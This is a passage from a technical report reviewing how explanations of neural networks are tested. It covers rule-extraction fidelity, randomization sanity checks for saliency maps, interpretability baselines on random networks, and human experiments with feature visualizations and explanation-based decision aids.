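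Other researchers extract rules that imitate the network's final answers, as TREPAN did, and their results vary widely. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods on simple networks that classify items by their links to one another. On one dataset, the new method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an older method reached 78.6% with 318. On another, it reached 99.9% with 31 rules. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports rules with 94% accuracy for a network with 96.3%, and treats similar accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. But at those accuracies, the rules and the network could disagree on 2.3% to 9.7% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap.

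The largest networks in these recent tests are language models fine-tuned to sort text, for example into spam and legitimate messages. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates such a model's internal activations into words from its vocabulary, then uses the presence or absence of a few of these words as conditions in a rule. Across six tasks with two possible answers, a rule with one condition matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 matched 88.8%. Gao and colleagues caution that the words do not carry their ordinary meanings, which makes the conditions harder to interpret than they look. One negative text, for example, activated both "worse" and "amazing", although it contained neither word.

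They also checked cases that the classifier got wrong, and the rules repeated 66.2% of 281 errors, where a coin toss would have repeated about half. Gao and colleagues then kept the same conditions but refitted their weights to the correct answers instead of the classifier's. Average fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the new rules still repeated 63.7% of the errors. The choice of conditions still depended on the classifier, but fitting their weights to its decisions added almost nothing. The 88.8% figure is therefore weak support for the claim that the rules capture how the classifier itself weighs evidence.

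## Saliency maps: tests on randomized networks

Unlike extracted rules, heatmaps don't produce answers that researchers can compare with the network's, so researchers needed an indirect test of whether attribution scores reflect what a trained network computes (claim 7). In the best-known test, researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, make the heatmap again and check whether it has changed.

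### How the maps are made

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one class, such as "dog", when the input is the image $x$, and let $x_i$ be one pixel. The simplest map is the **gradient** that Simonyan and colleagues used:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

**Integrated Gradients** moves in small steps from the reference input $x'$ to the real image. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

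$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

**SmoothGrad** reduces the speckle in another method's map $E$. It makes $N$ copies of the image, adds random noise $g_n$ to each, and averages the maps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n)$$

**Guided Backpropagation** changes how the computer works out the gradient. Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To find the gradient, the computer works backward from the class score, layer by layer, and at each ReLU it blocks the signal if the unit was off. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. If $f$ is the unit's activation and $R$ is the signal from the layer above, the signal that continues downward is

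$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } f > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result is no longer a true gradient, but it usually looks cleaner than one.

**Grad-CAM** works at a late layer. For each channel $k$, it averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions in the channel to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the channels' activations $A^k$ in proportion to these weights and keeps only the positive part:

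$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The map is coarse because a late layer has few positions. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying it by the Guided Backpropagation map.

### How the picture shows through

Multiplying gradients by the input can make a heatmap resemble the photograph regardless of what the network has learned. For example, a model with two input pixels and no hidden layers could compute $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for an image with one bright pixel ($x_1 = 0.9$) and one dark pixel ($x_2 = 0.1$). Suppose training set the weights to 1 and 4, and a researcher replaces them with the random weights 3 and −2.

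| Method | Scores with trained weights | Scores with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 4 | 3 and −2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.7 and −0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients (black reference input) | 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.7 and −0.2 |

The gradient is the list of weights, so the order of the pixels reverses when the weights change. When the gradient is multiplied by the input, the bright pixel ranks first with both sets of weights. SmoothGrad would not change the gradient scores, because a linear model has the same gradient for every image.

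With the trained weights, the multiplied scores add up to the model's output, 1.3, and the dark pixel's score is lower because that pixel contributes less to the output. But someone who sees the outline of a dog in such a map can't tell how much of the outline comes from the network and how much from the photograph.

### The 2018 tests

Researchers had often judged new saliency methods by how good the maps looked. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, compared some of these maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, even though an edge detector uses no network or training. A viewer who knows that the network classified the image as "dog" may mistake the dog's highlighted edges for the reason for that classification.

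"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first randomized a network's weights from the output layer downward until no learned weights remained, with a new map made at each stage. The main network, a large classifier of everyday photographs called Inception v3, took 17 stages. Another version of the test randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

The second test used small networks trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. The images came from two simple sets, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of items of clothing. The networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains why certain strokes make a 3 should look different for these networks than for one trained on the correct labels, because they never learned what makes a 3.

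Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with these measures:

- *Spearman rank correlation*, which shows whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. They calculated it both with the scores' plus and minus signs and without them.
- *Structural similarity (SSIM)*, which compares average brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch.
- *Correlation of edge directions (HOG)*, which shows whether lines in the two maps run the same way.

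On each measure, identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score about 0.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when the upper layers became random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed both tests. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues could see no difference between the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained network and a fully random one, so such a map would not help someone debug the network.

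Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of the object often remained visible after the weights had changed, as the two-pixel example suggests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same problem with shuffled labels. The shape of a handwritten 3 was still recognizable in a gradient-times-input map.

To see where the edges came from, Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a one-layer network that slides one 3 × 3 filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around that pixel are on. In an even patch of sky, the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. Where the sky meets a roof, a different set of units is on and the score changes. The edge therefore shows up even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues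 thought something similar might happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

The 2018 text wrongly stated that Guided Backpropagation was completely invariant to randomized weights. The corrected 2020 version says the maps are insensitive only to the higher layers. Randomizing the lower layers distorts them, although the map from a fully random network still looks much like the input image. Adebayo and colleagues say their overall findings stand. But the correction changes the diagnosis, because the maps depend on the lower layers, where networks detect edges and simple patterns, and hardly at all on the higher ones, where they tell classes apart. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still describes the map as similar "even after a global change of the model".

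### Signs and black pixels

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop version of the experiment, reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised the first objection before the full paper appeared. They replied in *A Note about* that, at least for Integrated Gradients, the similarity came from how the workshop paper compared the maps.

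The group had ignored the signs of the scores, so a pixel that counted for a digit looked the same as one that counted against it. It had also included the black background. With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if their other scores differ. Sundararajan and Taly found that two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 even when only half their entries are shared zeros.

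When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. The remaining similarity came from multiplying by the input, since two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.42. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They concluded only that the experiment had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy. The full version of *Sanity Checks* addressed the issue of signs by reporting rank correlations both with and without them.

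Later experiments also suggested that multiplying by the input makes maps less sensitive to randomized weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) omitted this step from Integrated Gradients and several related methods, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps was close to zero once the last layer was randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* kept the multiplication but computed a map for every class and removed pixels that mattered more for other classes. The resulting maps were much more sensitive to randomized weights than ordinary gradient times input. A small adjustment can thus make a failing method pass the test, but this is an improvement only if the adjusted map is also more faithful.

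### The choice of task

An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so a random network's saliency map may highlight the digit, as a trained network's map should. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the two maps could then match even if the method were perfectly faithful. They thought ordinary photographs with one centered object might cause the same problem.

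They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy.
- They paired photographs from two groups, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. It reached about 77% accuracy.

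Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all of these tasks. In the tasks with two objects, the maps from the trained networks highlighted the relevant one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization tests gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and that as a necessary condition the tests might be "too weak" to separate existing methods.

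Their evidence consists mainly of example images. It is also compatible with the corrected claim about Guided Backpropagation, because a fully trained network differs from a random one in both its lower and higher layers. A method could pass these tasks and still be insensitive to the higher layers of an ordinary image classifier.

The test results depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three systems that locate objects in photographs. They tried Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each, and scored by eye how the maps changed in 15 detections. All four methods scored 7 with the detector EfficientDet-D0. With Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1.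 Padmanabhan and colleagues took this to mean that some detectors are easier to explain than others. They also give a simpler reason for the Guided Backpropagation result, which is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and produces the plain gradient.

### Noise and surviving structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic objection, which is that random noise does very well on the original test. For a patch from two maps, $A$ and $B$, structural similarity is the product of two fractions. One compares the maps' average values, and the other compares their contrast and pattern:

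$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two maps in the patch, var is the variance of each map, and $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, so this fraction and the whole score are close to zero. A low score counts as a pass on this test. Adebayo and colleagues had compared gradient maps with pure noise to calibrate their measures, and the similarity was about zero on every measure. In deep ReLU networks gradients behave much like noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

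Binder and colleagues also found that a different kind of test gave the opposite ranking. They blurred the 30 regions of an image that a map scored highest and measured how much the network's confidence fell, assuming that a faithful map would pick regions the network relies on. On average over 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Some of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result. The team admitted that blurring is an imperfect test, because it produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

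Their explanation for the disagreement is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network's behavior in place, for three reasons:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either. In a photograph of a fish, the surface of the lake stayed irrelevant after the upper layers became random, and a faithful map should show that.
- Strongly active units tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them are. Suppose that one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By the formula that Binder and colleagues derived, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%.
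- Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The faithful response was for the map to stay largely the same.

They recommended using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect, and never to rank methods that pass.

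Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the speckle. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to account for only a small part of the differences. The other version of the test avoids comparing two maps at all. Hedström and colleagues measure the disorder (entropy) $\xi$ of the scores in the original map $e$ and in the map $\hat{e}$ from a fully random network, and calculate

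$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive value means that the map became more disordered when the network lost what it had learned.

### Passing as a necessary condition

A useless method can easily pass the original tests. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and draw the output as a heatmap. Any change to the weights would completely change the heatmap, even though it explains nothing about the network. Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition for faithfulness. It also doesn't show that a map helps anyone, which requires experiments with people.

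A faithful saliency map may fail the test by changing little after randomization if the lower layers still ignore the same pixels, or if the image contains only one object. A failure is most informative when the whole network is randomized and the trained network must rely on something other than the most conspicuous object. Few published tests meet both conditions.

The recent literature mostly treats the tests this way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomization as a measure of fidelity, which is roughly what this report calls faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) takes the same position, even though every attribution method it tested on a weather model collapsed completely once the whole network was random.

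The tests can still expose a problem that other measures miss. *FedXCrop* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on a network that detects diseases in photographs of crops. After the final classifier was randomized, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier layers were randomized too. SmoothGrad had also been better at pointing to diseased spots on the leaves. Given the randomization results, this is more likely because the spots stand out in the photographs than because SmoothGrad explains the network better.

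The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of a network and compared maps from a new method, SplitLRP, before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the similarity of edge directions was 0.99, which would be a clear failure, but structural similarity was only about 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns a network for medical images, cosine similarity stayed at 0.963 after randomization, but the overlap between the top tenth of image patches in the two maps fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and positive everywhere, so their cosine similarity was high even though the patches marked as most important had changed.

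Researchers have adapted to these problems in different ways. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports results for fully random networks, but it keeps rank correlation, which noise can also push toward zero. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the maps from trained and random weather models with each other and with the input, which directly checks whether the maps reproduce the input. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses a classifier whose scores for parts of an image add up almost exactly to its output. Randomization cut the correlation between old and new scores from 1 to about 0, but the near-exact sum is stronger evidence of faithfulness because it concerns the trained network.

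### Dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It defines a dead salmon as an explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a random network. Saliency maps are its first example, but it also collects reports of plausible results on random networks from probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits. The paper proposes a statistical test that works for any of these methods. The researcher measures how good the explanation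 of the trained network is ($T_{\text{obs}}$), then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomized networks and counts how many do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A low value means random networks rarely give such a good result.

The paper tries this on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one property. The first model was BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomized copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much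 of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the input and survives a pass through random layers. If we compare a probe only with guessing, we credit the network for that information, much as we credit it for the outline of the photograph in a gradient-times-input map.

Some findings survived comparison with random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the input representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing those representations through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added some knowledge of geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

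*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons "a low bar". It raises a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. This problem is related to the proofs that no attribution method can meet every intuitive requirement. The paper's smallest example has two internal units, A and B, which both copy the input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behavior perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Researchers can distinguish the two circuits by experimenting on the network itself, but not by comparing it with random networks. If a researcher switches B on while the input is off, the output turns on, which the circuit containing only A would not predict.

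## Experiments with people

Randomization tests can't show whether an explanation helps anyone, so researchers need experiments with people. In some experiments, participants use generated images to predict how a neuron will respond, and researchers compare the predictions with the network's activations. In others, participants do a task such as inspecting circuit boards with advice from an AI system, and researchers compare the participants' answers with the correct ones.

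### How feature visualization works

Training changes a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes one image to suit a single unit, which can be a neuron or a channel. The program starts with random noise and calculates the gradient of the unit's activation for each pixel. It moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process many times. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is the size of each step, then

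$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

For a channel, $a$ is usually the average activation over all positions in the image. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it produces an image that activates the unit as little as possible.

Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. On its own, it tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add regularization to steer the program toward readable images. One common technique shifts and rotates the image slightly at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. But regularized images partly reflect what the researchers wanted them to look like.

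### Predicting what activates a neuron

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that generated images show what causes a neuron to activate better than photographs do (claim 13). *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from each. Participants studied reference images that activated one channel of an image classifier very strongly or very weakly. They then saw two new photographs and guessed which one activated the channel more. Borowski and colleagues made this easy by taking one photograph from each extreme of activation, because they wanted to estimate the most that the reference images could help.

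The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with generated reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which were meant only as a simple baseline. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again worked better, and participants who knew this kind of network did no better than the others. Choosing channels that seemed especially easy to interpret made no significant difference either.

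This test may have favored photographs, because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Someone can correctly pick a new photograph of a baseball without knowing whether the channel detects the ball or its stitching. The result shows that generated images are less useful than photographs for predicting which other photographs activate a channel. It doesn't show whether generated images are better for isolating what causes the activation.

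In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict how changes to an image affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes and not to its whole face should be able to choose correctly.

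Fifty people took the test in each of five groups. Four groups were right about 67% of the time: those who saw generated images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images and still scored 60%, perhaps because they assumed that the main object mattered. Generated images therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, about as much as photographs did. A square patch can't separate fine details, so generated images might still help with those. But this is the most direct test of claim 13, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant advantage for generated images.

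*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, which was also used in the two earlier experiments. Larger networks might have been easier to interpret because they have more units and might not need to represent several features with each one. The largest network had 13 times as many weights and biases as GoogLeNet, and some networks had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. Photographs helped more than generated images in every network.

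Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs with less extreme activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with generated reference images and also dropped sharply with reference photographs. People had evidently learned what activates a unit most, but could infer little from this about how it responds to more ordinary images. Most images a network processes are ordinary, so this seriously limits what either kind of reference image can explain.

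### Generated images that mislead

A generated image can also be entirely wrong about a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut when someone visualizes it. They started with a feather unit $F$ and a donut unit $D$ from an ordinary network. They added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or a generated image, and combined the three into a new unit $A$:

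$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

Here $k$ is a large constant. When the input is a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. Feature visualization starts with noise, for which $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and the program moves the image toward a donut. Geirhos and colleagues could do this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use the trick to deceive an outside auditor, though the researchers thought this would rarely be plausible.

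They found a related problem in a network that nobody had manipulated. Each unit in the last layer of an image classifier stands for a known class, such as "cat", so they could compare how the network processes cat photographs with how it processes the image generated for "cat". They scored how similar the activations were in each layer. A score of 1 meant the two were as similar as photographs from the same class, and 0 meant they were no more similar than photographs from different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

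Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a generated image may have unusual colors and textures. But the low scores continued into layers where Olah's group had described units that detect parts of objects. This suggests that the generated images activate the final unit largely by a different route than photographs do. The comparison covered only last-layer units in one network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining feature visualization with other methods, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also expected people to combine it with other tools, so this advice conflicts more with their claim about causes than with their general promise.

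### Explanations as decision aids

The promises about saliency maps and DARPA's program concerned users more directly. People who saw explanations were supposed to get better at deciding which outputs to trust (claim 8) and to perform better with the system (claim 10). To test this, researchers have to separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the AI's prediction. Suppose inspectors are right 70% of the time alone, 80% with an AI's predictions, and 81% with predictions and explanations. Predictions and explanations together add 11 points, but only one of those points comes from the explanations.

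Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran an experiment with 300 people. Half predicted whether a person had a high income, using US census data, and half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, using the COMPAS data. For each task, one group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a rule explaining it.

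On the income task, both groups with AI help did better than the group without it, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did about equally well. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations did not significantly widen that gap. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

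Single experiments can easily miss a small effect, so researchers have pooled their results in meta-analyses. To compare different tasks, they divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much individual scores vary:

$$g = \frac{\text{mean with explanations} - \text{mean without}}{s}$$

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles. AI predictions with explanations had an effect of 0.59 compared with no help, but only 0.07 compared with predictions alone, which was not statistically significant.

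Haag (2026) of the University of Bamberg, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analyzed three times as many articles, including some of the same ones. AI support with explanations had an effect of 0.52 on task performance compared with no help (4,589 participants) and 0.09 compared with AI predictions alone (7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people without them, rather than the 50% expected with no effect.

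Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by asking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups improperly, excluded participants afterward or reported results selectively. In the comparison with AI predictions alone, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

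The small average doesn't seem to come mainly from large benefits in some experiments cancelling out large harms in others. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.1. The effect also did not differ significantly between explanations that highlighted important features, gave similar examples, or described what would change the prediction.

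In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This finding relies partly on comparing different experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns people to see explanations or not.

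Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI worked well together when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment they cite, an AI identified birds with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

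People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, by 0.30, though this estimate was uncertain and rested on only 24 effect sizes.

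None of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them might explain the difference. Feedback alone is evidently not enough to make explanations useful, because Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not significantly help.

### The factory experiment

The clearest exception to these small effects comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing or wrong component. Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap of where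 the defect might be. The final analysis covered 48 workers, 26 of whom had heatmaps.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% without heatmaps to 96.3% with them. The mean error rate fell about threefold and the median fell fivefold. Workers with heatmaps took no longer to decide, and nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%.

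Senoner and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Here the AI was a deep neural network, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
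| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers mainly by making them less likely to reject correct advice. The AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards. The percentages in the table imply that a typical worker without a heatmap wrongly overruled it about 13 times, and one with a heatmap about three times. The AI's five mistakes led to less than one error per worker in either group. Workers with heatmaps caught more of those mistakes, but five boards are too few to show how well people would cope with a less accurate system.

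The radiologists also followed correct predictions more often when they saw heatmaps. But they overruled fewer of the wrong ones, and they found no more lesions than they did without heatmaps. The AI made only five mistakes here too, so the drop in overruling may be due to chance. Still, we would expect such a drop if the heatmaps simply made the AI more persuasive. DARPA wanted users to trust a system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, and the radiologists improved only on the first.

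### Why the heatmaps might have helped

The factory workers could easily check what the heatmap showed, because it highlighted a particular component that they could compare with the same spot on the faultless board. A worker who saw only a low score had to search the whole board. In the reoffending task, by contrast, a rule might show participants which facts about a defendant led to the prediction, but they had no way to check whether that defendant had reoffended.

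Expertise seems to have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The share of defects found rose by about 11 points in both groups. The photograph of a faultless board may have given the online participants most of the knowledge they needed. Expert knowledge could matter more for X-rays, where no reference image shows how the same patient would look without disease.

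The factory AI was also unusually simple. It calculated how closely each board resembled photographs of faultless ones, using structural similarity, the measure Adebayo and colleagues used to compare saliency maps. The heatmap marked where the board differed most. Senoner and colleagues describe no neural network in this system. Their result is good evidence that workers benefit when software points to a suspicious spot, but only weak evidence for the benefit of explaining a neural network. The radiologists' smaller gain of 4.7 points is more relevant to the promises about saliency maps.

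Both results show that the heatmaps were useful, but not that they were faithful. If a separate program had marked the same defects without access to the AI's calculations, the workers would probably have done just as well. A faithful explanation can also fail to help, for instance because users cannot check it or don't understand it.

The experiments on neurons come closer to testing faithfulness, because the correct answer is the neuron's real activation. If participants do better with an image than without one, the image must contain some true information about the neuron. If they do badly, either the image is misleading or they can't read it.

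### Repairing models and teaching people

The meta-analyses barely cover other promised uses, such as repairing a model (claim 9). *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. Some saw statistics about the data, some saw which features the model relied on, and some saw both. The model improved most in the group that saw both. This is encouraging for claim 9, but every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. The model was also a random forest (a collection of decision trees), not a neural network.

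In another experiment, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels from examples. Those given explanations of how a small change to a case would alter the answer later got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 59.0% for those given no explanations. The answers came from a known formula, so participants learned something experts already knew. But claim 4, about rule extraction, and claim 18, about circuits, require people to discover something new.

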